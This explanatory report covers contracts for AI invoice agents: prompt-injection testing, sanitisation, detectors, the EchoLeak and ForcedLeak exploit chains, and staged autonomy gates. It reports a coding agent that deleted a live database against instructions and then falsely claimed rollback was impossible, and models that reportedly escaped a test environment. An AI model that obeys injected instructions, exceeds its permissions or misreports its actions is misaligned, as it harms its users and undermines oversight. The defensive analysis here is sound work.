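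Running the model costs little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each attempt used 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, 3,000 attempts would cost about $600. The tester's time would cost far more. A customer that pays $60,000 a year could reasonably accept one independent test that the vendor commissions for all its customers, and pay only for a shorter test of its own settings.

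Retesting is likely to cause the most friction. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1, so an annual test would cover a given model for only part of the year. A vendor that relies on a hosted model may be unable to keep an old version running for one customer, and a 30-day wait would delay urgent security fixes. The parties could let the vendor install such fixes at once and test them afterwards. For minor updates, they could rerun the attacks that succeeded before, repeating each several times because an attack may not work every time. They could then run the full adaptive test only when the vendor introduces a new model or tool.

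If every failed test meant heavy damages, the vendor would have reason to insist on a lenient tester and narrow test goals. A temporary loss of permissions and fees gives it a reason to repair the agent quickly. Hiding a failed run should carry a harsher penalty, such as immediate termination of the contract, because the rest of the clause depends on honest reports.

### What certificates test

Vendors often offer a certificate or an audit report instead of a custom test. The best-known ones mostly cover how a company manages its work, so a vendor can have one and still sell an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in an invoice.

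In a SOC 2 report, an auditor judges the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always in scope, and the vendor can add subjects such as confidentiality and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months. A SOC 2 report is good evidence that the vendor removes former employees' accounts and reviews changes to its software, but the criteria set no maximum success rate for prompt-injection attacks. If the vendor lists quarterly injection tests among its controls, a Type 2 report can confirm that the tests took place, though the attacks may have been weak. The report may also leave out subcontractors, possibly including the company that trained the model.

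ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and assessments of the effects on people. An auditor checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it. A certified vendor should be able to show the buyer where it has considered prompt injection, but it may have decided to accept the risk and still kept its certificate.

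AIUC-1 gives a buyer better evidence about hostile invoices than the other two certificates because it includes adversarial testing by an outside party. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched this standard for AI agents in 2025 and links the certificate to insurance. The test result applies only to the version, tools and permissions that the assessor examined. A buyer should ask for the test report behind the certificate and compare it with the elements of its own contract clause, particularly whether the tester adapted its attacks and what the agent had permission to do.

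### What would settle the dispute

Vendors and sceptics could resolve much of their disagreement if they knew whether agents that do well in tests suffer fewer successful attacks in use. How to measure agent security is still unsettled. In January 2026 CAISI asked companies how they measure and improve the security of their agents, MeriTalk reported. Field studies supply part of the answer. For example, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* examines how common injections are on live web pages and what they are meant to achieve. To connect this with test results, researchers would also need to know how many hostile messages each agent read and how many it obeyed.

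A single buyer will rarely have enough data to tell which of two agents is safer. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time against one agent and 1% against the other, and each agent reads 20 hostile invoices a year. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.02 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so both buyers will probably see none. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would expect 20 successful attacks at the lower rate and 200 at the higher, which is a clear difference. Vendors could pool these counts through a neutral body without naming customers, and a buyer's contract could require its vendor to take part. The counts would omit attacks that nobody noticed, so the body would also have to check a sample of logs.

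Because new attacks keep appearing, researchers need to test whether agents' scores predict how well they resist later attacks. They could record the scores in January and attack the same versions in July, using only methods that first appeared after January. If the agents that did well in January also did well in July, passing a test would be some evidence that an agent can resist future attacks. Dziemian and colleagues hope to provide quarterly updates through further competitions, which could supply the new attacks.

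A buyer can check whether a test result holds on its own systems by sending its live agent harmless attacks at random, such as invoices with hidden text that asks it to add a particular word to a ledger note. If the agent obeys about as often as it did in the test, the result holds, at least for attacks of that kind. If it obeys much more often, the buyer should reduce the agent's permissions before a criminal finds the same weakness.

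## Whether a vendor can promise to sanitise inputs

A buyer may want the vendor to promise to sanitise everything the agent reads, which is simpler than a test clause. The term "sanitise" comes from database security, where programmers can do it reliably. Vendors of AI agents use it for several quite different techniques, only some of which can support a firm promise.

### From databases to ordinary language

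Suppose a web form has a field for a supplier's name, and a program places the entry between single quotation marks in a database command. If the name is O'Neill, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to run the rest as a command. SQL injection exploits this weakness. To prevent it, the program "escapes" the apostrophe, usually by doubling it, so the database treats it as part of the name. Escaping works because a database language has a fixed grammar in which only a few characters can end a piece of text. It also leaves the name unchanged, since the database still stores "O'Neill".

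Ordinary language has no punctuation mark that turns information into an order, and an honest supplier and a fraudster may both write "please pay the account below". Reddy and Gujral (2025) conclude in *EchoLeak* that checking inputs against a fixed format, which works against SQL injection, cannot reliably stop prompt injection.

Escaping helps against attackers who forge the markers that separate data fields. But a model may also accept markers that only resemble the real ones, so a filter has to strip a wide range of characters. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) points out that web addresses and file paths contain many of the same characters. In its tests, stripping them made attacks less successful but greatly reduced the agents' usefulness.

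Microsoft recommends "prompt sanitization" as one of several defences, but advises companies to design their systems to assume that injection is inevitable. Describing its own practice, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which make attacks less likely to succeed. A vendor can promise the result of a deterministic defence, and for a probabilistic one it can promise to run the defence and report how well it performs.

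### Removing hidden text and instructions

Attackers can hide instructions in white text on a white background or in characters that do not print. Ordinary software can remove both before the model reads the document. It would probably have removed the invisible instructions in the invoice fraud that Sublime Security reported. The software should detect nearly all text hidden by methods the vendor has listed, but may detect none hidden by other methods. False alarms are mostly harmless, although some legitimate emails contain hidden text, such as the preview line that appears in an inbox.

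The filter does not remove instructions in plain sight. Some vendors therefore try to remove anything that looks like an instruction, which is much riskier. *PISanitizer* (2025) tested this on AgentDojo and reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 3%. Agents under attack also completed 67% of their tasks instead of 40%, because fewer attacks distracted them. But in 11 of 13 cases it examined, the text contained harmless instructions that the task needed. One example is a request to pay a bill, where the filter cannot determine whether the account is genuine. *PISanitizer* suggests having a person confirm payments, which would also protect a buyer without a filter.

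### Detecting suspicious text

A detector is a small model that reads each piece of outside text and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. If the estimate is high, the harness discards the text or stops and asks a person. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 freely available detectors on the kind of text agents receive from their tools. The results for five of them show that one score is a poor predictor of another.

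| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

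τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and code. The false alarms in the table occurred at each detector's normal setting. For the attacks, Liu adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. One of PIGuard's false alarms was a message confirming a password update. Its high score on BIPIA has a simple explanation, since its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate for a detector that would miss nearly every attack on the buyer's agent.

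Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, found the same problem in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) by training detectors on 18 collections of text. On new examples from familiar collections, they scored 0.996 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912. Some detectors had partly learned to recognise where a text came from, such as an archive of harmless emails.

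Even the best detector in Liu's study would leave the invoice agent's buyer with a lot of work. If the agent reads five pieces of text for each of 10,000 invoices a year, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 500 false alarms. If 20 of the invoices are hostile and the detector catches 82% of them, it raises about 16 real alarms and misses about four attacks. The clerk would then see about 30 false alarms for every real one, and might start dismissing them all. Horizon-Labs raised fewer false alarms at its normal setting. However, Liu tested only fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew the detector would probably do better. Liu could not include commercial detectors, so a buyer has to ask the vendors of those detectors for comparable figures.

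Guard models also differ in how much ordinary work they stop an agent from completing. *CT0* (2026) reports a small experiment in which one guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A buyer should therefore ask for the numbers of successful attacks and completed tasks from the same test.

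Detectors do worst when an attack contains no suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the paired emails apart, so neither was much better than chance. This is unsurprising because a detector given only the email has no record of what the user authorised.

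TechTarget Japan's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026) ("Why can't prompt injection be prevented?") is based on a talk at the NDC Security 2026 conference by Jason Ross, who leads work on product security at Salesforce. Ross has spent about four years attacking generative AI systems to test them, and compares the attacks to persuasion and social engineering. In one method, the attacker begins with harmless conversation and gradually asks for more, so a filter that checks each message separately may miss the attack. An attacker can also plant instructions in an internal wiki or a system log, where a filter on incoming email would not catch them. These examples are good reasons not to rely on a filter alone. However, the better detectors in Liu's study show that the article's introduction is too broad in stating that conventional input filtering does not work.

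### Marking sources and ranking instructions

Microsoft's Spotlighting technique changes outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The software may put random markers around the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the text in a form the model can decode. The model also has standing instructions not to obey anything in the marked text.

*PARSE* (2026) compared Spotlighting with several other defences, including its own system for cleaning documents. Agents using Spotlighting completed 92.6% of their legitimate tasks, the highest share, and resisted attacks better than agents with no defence. Attacks succeeded least often against *PARSE*'s own system, but 15.6% still worked. Source marking raises no false alarms in the usual sense, because it blocks nothing. It fails when the model follows instructions in the marked text anyway. The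 experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to expect this, since style influenced their models more than labels did.

Developers also train models to prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's, and both over anything a tool returns. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) traces this approach to 2024 work that trained models on artificial conflicts between instructions, and describes prompt injection as a special case of this ranking failing. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found uneven results across leading models. It also found that a model may follow its operator's rules when a user challenges them but break them when the conflicting instruction comes through a tool. A vendor's figures for resisting hostile users are therefore weak evidence that its agent will resist malicious instructions in an invoice it reads through a tool.

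Ranking can also make a model worse at judging what its user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that even when the email made no false claim of authority, SecAlign, the Llama model trained to resist injection, sent unrequested replies 85.1% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the original model. They suggest that the training suppressed responses to familiar attack patterns without teaching the model the limits of its authority. A vendor should therefore report both the attack success rate, which measures how often attacks get past the ranking, and how often the agent ignores a genuine approval, which is the closest equivalent to a false alarm.

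### Blocking links

Software can also check what the agent sends out. If an agent's answer includes an image from an outside address, the user's app may load it automatically, which sends the attacker any stolen data placed in that address. A filter can block every link and image that is not on an approved list, whatever the model produces. Glean, which sells AI assistants for workplaces, documents a version that checks whether each link has a legitimate source, such as a trusted tool, the user or a trusted domain. The customer can have all other links removed.

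A complete and correct list of approved addresses should stop every leak through an unapproved one. It doesn't prevent a false payment or stop a supplier's prices from leaking in an ordinary email reply. It can also wrongly block links that staff need. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* states that the product removes web addresses by default, so customers have to add their own sources before they can finish connecting them. The list can also be wrong, as Microsoft's and Salesforce's were in 2025.

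### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put confidential data into the address of an image. Loading the image would then send the data out without the employee clicking anything. Ravia (2025) describes how his team at Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

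Three safeguards failed. The detector missed the email because the instructions in it seemed to address a human colleague and never mentioned AI. The filter that removed outside links recognised only one way of writing them. The browser was supposed to load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from elsewhere on request. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks, but he has a point that the industry considered all three safeguards best practice. To his knowledge, no setting available to a customer's administrator would have prevented the attack.

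Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June and had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now also strips the relevant kinds of link and embedded image from outside content. This closes a known route but does not stop the model from following instructions in an email.

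### ForcedLeak

The ForcedLeak vulnerability affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, when a customer also used Salesforce's web form for sales enquiries. An attacker could write instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent could collect customer data and send it out in an image address.

The list of approved addresses was the safeguard that failed. It identified domains by name, with no check on who owned them, and included one whose registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought that domain for about $5.

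Noma Security reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September, 42 days after the report, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. It also regained control of the expired domain. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* includes a remark that Salesforce's security team does not give timelines for fixes. A customer that wanted a deadline would therefore have needed one in its contract.

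The repair meant that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. In August, Salesforce had also made its standard agent actions require human confirmation more often, for instance before cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give the risk of prompt injection as the reason, without mentioning ForcedLeak, and recommend that customers also require confirmation for sensitive actions they build themselves.

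Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*) only that its patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. It did not claim to have stopped agents from following hostile text. That caution was prudent, since in April 2026 OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded further leaks through prompt injection in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, despite earlier patches. The OECD entry is an incident monitor's classification of a news report and does not prove that criminals stole anything.

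### Three wordings for the invoice agent

If a hostile PDF passes through the vendor's filters and its instructions cause the invoice agent to send another supplier's prices to a stranger, whether the buyer has a claim depends on how the contract describes sanitisation.

| Wording | What would breach it | What the buyer would have to prove | Whether the vendor can keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All inputs will be sanitised" | Any hostile instruction that reaches the model, or only an input that skipped the filter | What "sanitised" means, and what happened to this PDF | No on the strict reading; easily on the loose one |
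| "Industry-standard measures" | Protection below what comparable vendors provide | What comparable vendors did at the time | Yes, even with a weak detector |
| A list of named controls | A missing control, log entry, update or notice | That the vendor did not do a specific thing by a specific date | Yes, if it controls the software concerned |

The parties can read "all inputs will be sanitised" in two ways, even though it sounds like the strongest wording. The buyer will argue that the vendor promised clean text, an outcome nobody can currently guarantee. The vendor will argue that it promised to run a filter and did so, even if the filter catches 2% of attacks. A court might choose either meaning, and some legal systems interpret an ambiguous clause against whoever drafted it, so a buyer that wrote the clause could lose.

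A vendor can keep a promise to use "industry-standard measures", and would probably breach it by having no protection. Proving any lesser failure would require expert witnesses, who could honestly disagree. Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 are both widely used detectors, but on the same attacks the first caught 69.4% and the second caught 0.5%. Microsoft's safeguards before EchoLeak would probably have met this standard, so a customer would have had no claim under the clause if data had leaked.

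A list of named controls is longer and less impressive, but the buyer can check it. For the invoice agent it might look like this:

| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The vendor shall apply the controls to email text, attachments, text in images, bank transfer descriptions and all other tool output. The agent shall pass any file that a control cannot read to a clerk. |
| Hidden text | The vendor shall remove text that a person viewing the document would not see. |
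| Detector | The vendor shall state the detector's name, version and setting. Each quarter it shall report how many planted attacks the detector caught and how many ordinary invoices it stopped. |
| Outbound links | The agent shall not send data to an address the buyer has not approved, whether directly or through another service. The vendor shall check each month who owns every approved domain. |
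| Logging | The vendor shall keep the original input, the altered version and the detector's verdict for 12 months. |
| Update times | Within three days of confirming a bypass, the vendor shall block it or switch off the affected function. Within 45 days it shall correct the fault. |
| Notice of bypasses | Within three days of confirming a bypass, the vendor shall tell the buyer which function it affects and what to switch off. |

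The duty on outbound links is an outcome duty, and it includes the words "through another service" because of EchoLeak. The ownership check would have caught the expired domain in ForcedLeak. The vendor cannot guarantee what the detector will catch, so its main duties for the detector are to run it and report its results. If the hostile PDF got past every control and the agent emailed the prices to an approved address, the vendor would still have kept all these promises. The buyer needs the limits on the agent's access for that case.

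Vendors will object most to the deadlines. Salesforce's 42 days would have met the 45-day limit, but Microsoft's four months would not. A large vendor may need time to find variants of an attack and test the repair on many products, and a smaller one may depend on its model developer. Separating containment from repair helps, because switching off images in an agent's answers is faster than redesigning how it handles them.

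The vendor also has a reason to keep a bypass secret until it has a fix, because a warning to thousands of customers might reach criminals. The notice clause therefore doesn't require the vendor to explain how the attack works. A customer told in January 2025 to suspend Copilot or stop it from reading outside email could have protected itself, even though no ordinary setting would have helped.

### Evidence for a stronger promise

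A vendor could reasonably promise more if its protection did not depend on recognising hostile language. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this for payments. It separates free text, such as the body of an email, from labelled fields, such as the recipient in a transaction record. However the email is worded, software refuses to pay an account that appears only in free text, unless the user named the account or a fixed rule allows it.

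Their system also sanitises inputs, using fixed rules to remove passages that address the agent, as well as claims that a payee's account has changed. A model may reconsider some refused payments, but never one to an account in the removed text. Without this restriction, the model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the task was to pay a bill.

Lim and colleagues tested the system on three models and four groups of AgentDojo tasks. The benchmark's standard attack never sent money or data to an attacker's chosen target. A stronger set of attacks, written by a model trained for the purpose, succeeded 0.6% of the time on average. These results are less conclusive than they look because one of the fixed rules removes text in the benchmark's own attack format, and the stronger attacks were replayed without adapting to the defence. The check on accounts is better evidence because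 it follows from how the software works.

That check assumes attackers cannot write in the labelled fields. This might be false for an invoice agent if a tool reads the PDF and copies the account number into a field called "recipient", because the fraudster's number would then look trustworthy. Before relying on a promise that the agent will never pay an account found only in outside text, the buyer should have an independent engineer confirm which tools can fill that field. The buyer should also have a tester who knows the rules try to get round them, and run last year's invoices through the system to count the legitimate payments it refuses.

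A promise about detection, such as catching 95% of attacks while stopping fewer than 1% of ordinary invoices, would need different evidence. Fomin's results suggest that the tester should use the buyer's own documents and attacks from sources the detector's developer has never used. The figures would have to hold against attackers who could adapt to the detector, and again the next quarter against attacks developed since the promise was made. Even then, the vendor should promise a rate only for a stated test, with a fee reduction if the detector falls short, because neither party can count unnoticed attacks.

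## Granting autonomy in stages

Staged autonomy lets a buyer learn how an agent handles the buyer's own mailbox while the agent does work that can do little harm. Tests and filters cannot show this in advance. Before each stage that requires less human approval, the agent must pass an autonomy gate, which is a set of written conditions. The gates belong in the contract because the vendor holds much of the evidence, and because an update or a busy manager could otherwise quickly switch on automatic payments.

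### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were ranking automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for undersea machines that people control from a distance, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent works without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role:

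1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise affect its work.

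The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adapts these into four levels of human involvement. The middle two treat payments differently. When human and agent "collaborate", the human approves significant steps, such as making a payment. When the agent "operates" and the human "approves", the human approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

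*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a third scale, which is part of a control scheme called TGP. The scale runs from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can act alone and delegate authority to other agents.

| Stage of the invoice agent | Closest role in Feng and colleagues | Closest level in IMDA | TGP level |
|---|---|---|---|
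| Reads invoices and flags mismatches | Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | A1 |
| Drafts payments for a clerk to enter | Collaborator | Agent proposes, human operates | A1 |
| Submits payments, each of which a clerk approves | Approver | Agent and human collaborate | A2 |
| Releases small payments alone | Approver | Agent operates, human approves | A3 |

The scales differ on where the important steps are. In the roles by Feng and colleagues, the clerk is an approver in both of the last two stages, but money leaves without human review only in the last. The level numbers also differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues make the user a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A contract that permits "level 3 autonomy" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it should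 list the actions the agent may take without approval.

### Access and reversibility

The first two stages have the same level on two of the scales, but drafting gives the agent write access to a payment queue. Feng and colleagues treat access to tools as separate from autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may ask permission at every step. A buyer can therefore make an agent safer by removing a tool, without adding approvals.

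Singapore's Government Technology Agency increased access step by step when it introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. According to IMDA, the agency first limited them to its own employees and to non-critical systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies, and contractors will follow. A buyer of the invoice agent could begin with 20 long-standing suppliers. It should avoid adding suppliers and removing approvals in the same week, because it would struggle to tell which change had caused a problem.

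Reversibility affects risk separately from autonomy. IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. More autonomy makes errors more likely, and errors do more harm when the action can't be undone. IMDA lists payments and messages to outsiders among the irreversible actions that should need human approval.

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. It used these scores to set the autonomy of the agent that handles the requests.

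- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it.
- The remaining 10%, including security changes, are off limits to the agent.

The case study gives no error rates. Its classification also works better for mistakes than for attacks. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible, which is true of an accidental reset. If an attacker tricks the agent into resetting an employee's password, a second reset will lock the attacker out, but the attacker may already have read the employee's emails. When a buyer sorts actions by reversibility, it should ask what an attacker could do before anyone reverses them.

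### What the cyber agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy increase as evidence from continuous evaluation accumulates. Organisations should also reduce both after failures. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. Under this rule, the invoice agent doesn't have to, because the payment service can compare each amount with a limit.

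The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the invoice agent should never reach the last stage, and perhaps should not read suppliers' prices at all. A buyer could answer that a $500 payment to a known supplier is low-risk even though paying suppliers in general is not. That is reasonable if software enforces the limit.

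Later advice takes the same approach. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice that organisations should first work out how much autonomy an agent needs, then regularly reassess whether the amount granted still fits their risk tolerance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. None of this guidance sets a number of clean transactions or a maximum error rate, so the parties have to choose their own.

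### Gates for the invoice agent

The table is for a buyer that handles 10,000 invoices a year and has adopted the separated design, in which the payment service takes account numbers only from a file of confirmed details. All the figures are starting points for negotiation.

| Stage | Permitted actions | Evidence required to enter | Who decides | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Read invoices and the ledger; flag mismatches to a clerk | Working logs, a tested stop control, and proof that the agent's account cannot write, send or pay | Head of accounts and security lead | Access outside its scope or a gap in the logs; the buyer switches the agent off |
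| 2. Drafting | Also prepare payments and replies in a separate queue; a clerk enters or sends them | 1,000 live invoices, including a month-end, with the right supplier and amount on 99%; no leaks in the injection test | Head of accounts and security lead | A draft that contains another supplier's data or an unconfirmed account |
| 3. Acting with approval | Also submit payments to confirmed accounts; the payment service holds each one until a clerk approves | 2,000 drafts over three months, of which clerks had to correct fewer than 1%; clerks catch 19 of 20 planted errors; the payment service refuses every forbidden request | Finance director and security lead | A submission that follows hidden instructions; clerks miss more than 2 of 20 planted errors in a quarter |
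| 4. Small payments alone | Also release payments of up to $500 each and $5,000 a day in total without approval | 5,000 submissions over six months, none to the wrong supplier; the adaptive injection test passed with approval switched off; a successful stop and rollback drill | Finance director and security lead, who must renew the permission every six months | A payment to the wrong supplier, an obeyed test injection, or a new model or tool |

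The evidence is based on what the agent proposed, before any clerk corrected it. If the buyer counted completed payments instead, the clerk's corrections could hide the agent's errors until the clerk stopped checking. The last injection test runs without clerk approval for the same reason.

The daily limit is as important as the limit on each payment. An attacker who got the agent to split an $88,000 claim into $500 payments would need 176 of them. Without a daily limit, the agent could make them all in one morning. With a limit of $5,000 a day, they would take 18 working days, and a weekly check of the bank statement would find the pattern before more than $25,000 had been paid.

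Two people must approve each promotion, and one of them must not benefit from a smaller accounts team. The vendor supplies evidence but has no vote. Either approver can move the agent back immediately without the vendor's consent, and software should do so automatically where it can detect the trigger. The agencies' joint guidance recommends such automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. The agent normally drops only one stage, because managers would have a strong reason to explain triggers away if every one sent it back to the beginning.

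When clerks fail the planted-error check, the agent goes back to drafting, even though it may have done nothing wrong, because clerks who have to enter a payment themselves are more likely to notice the amount. Staff should know that the company plants errors, and the payment service should block any planted payment that a clerk approves.

The law may rule out the last stage, however good the evidence is, for an agent that makes decisions about people, such as one that screens job applicants.

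### Whether human approval works

The safety of Stage 3 depends on how attentive the clerk is. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver's role, and the evidence suggests that it is common.

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which includes usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. That can suit programmers, who can usually undo a change to a file, but a clerk can't stop a payment by interrupting the agent after the money has been sent.

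Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because perhaps 93% of the requests deserved approval. Doctors' responses to drug-safety alerts are hard to interpret for the same reason. A 2006 review of studies by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant warnings a day can easily dismiss an important one.

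IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may indicate rubber-stamping, but both measures are ambiguous because a good agent gives its reviewers little to reject. If 1% of the invoice agent's drafts are wrong, a clerk who approves everything without reading will still be right 99% of the time. The company can tell careful clerks from careless ones by planting errors, because it then knows which drafts they should have rejected.

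The approval screen also affects what a clerk can catch. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, with a written justification for the riskiest actions. For payments, the screen should take the supplier, the order and the usual amount directly from the ledger, because an attacker who has hijacked the agent also controls any summary it writes for the clerk.

Some products let one approval cover many later actions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, asks for approval before it edits files, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval of a shell command, which can run almost any program on the computer, is permanent for that project or command. Tencent's monitoring can require new approval if a later command looks suspicious. This design reduces fatigue, but an "always allow" button on an invoice agent would let a tired clerk move the agent to stage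 4 before it has passed the gate. The contract should state that each approval covers one payment, for one amount.

A gate also fails if it exists only as an instruction to the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The instruction did not remove its ability to delete data, and the agent deleted his live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode for planning without acting. Agents have also exceeded their limits on a larger scale without any prompt injection. In July 2026,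 OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The approval step therefore has to run in software that the agent cannot change, and it has to block payments when the clerk is unavailable or the approval system is down. The clerk may still miss a bad payment through inattention. Approval should be treated as a way to catch some errors while the buyer gathers evidence, and the limits on accounts and amounts have to hold even if the clerk approves everything.

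### Why a model update reopens a gate

An operating record, like a test result, applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives the example of a release that raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but performs 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as the ban on unauthorised changes. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would approve the release.

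Song would instead test each scenario separately and require the agent to succeed on every one of several runs. This is demanding, because an agent that handles a scenario correctly 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of ten successes in a row. For the invoice agent, the scenarios should include a duplicate invoice, a supplier with new bank details and a failed ledger lookup. When the lookup fails, the agent should pass the invoice to a clerk. Song warns against treating a failed lookup as a negative answer, which here could mean concluding that the invoice had not been paid. Worked examples support the method, but no controlled experiment does.

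Opinions differ on which changes to an agent need a full review. IMDA would give minor edits to an agent's instructions a lighter review and reserve the full one for material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy. Song argues that the parts of a long set of instructions affect one another, so an edit that fixes one case routinely breaks another. The two positions are compatible if the lighter review reruns every payment scenario, which software can do overnight.

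Changes the buyer makes can also invalidate the evidence. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed, with a faster procedure for minor updates. By the same logic, a buyer that connects the invoice agent to a second mailbox should revisit the gate decision, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

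Frequent updates could keep an agent at stage 3 most of the time. If a new model arrived every ten weeks and the buyer took six weeks to repeat its checks, the agent would pay small invoices alone for only four weeks in ten. The vendor can avoid this by running the new version in read-only mode alongside the old one, on the same invoices, and switching over once the new version has passed the buyer's checks. After an urgent security fix, a clerk approves every payment until the tests are complete.

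### Logs, suspension and rollback

The gates depend on records that the agent cannot alter. The agencies' joint guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete records. The contract can require the vendor to copy the logs daily to storage the buyer controls. Each entry should give the stage in force, the agent's version, who approved the payment, and what that person saw on the screen. The buyer also needs a record of each promotion, with the evidence and the names of the people who decided. If the vendor delivers no logs for a day, the agent drops a stage, because nobody can check that it still meets its conditions.

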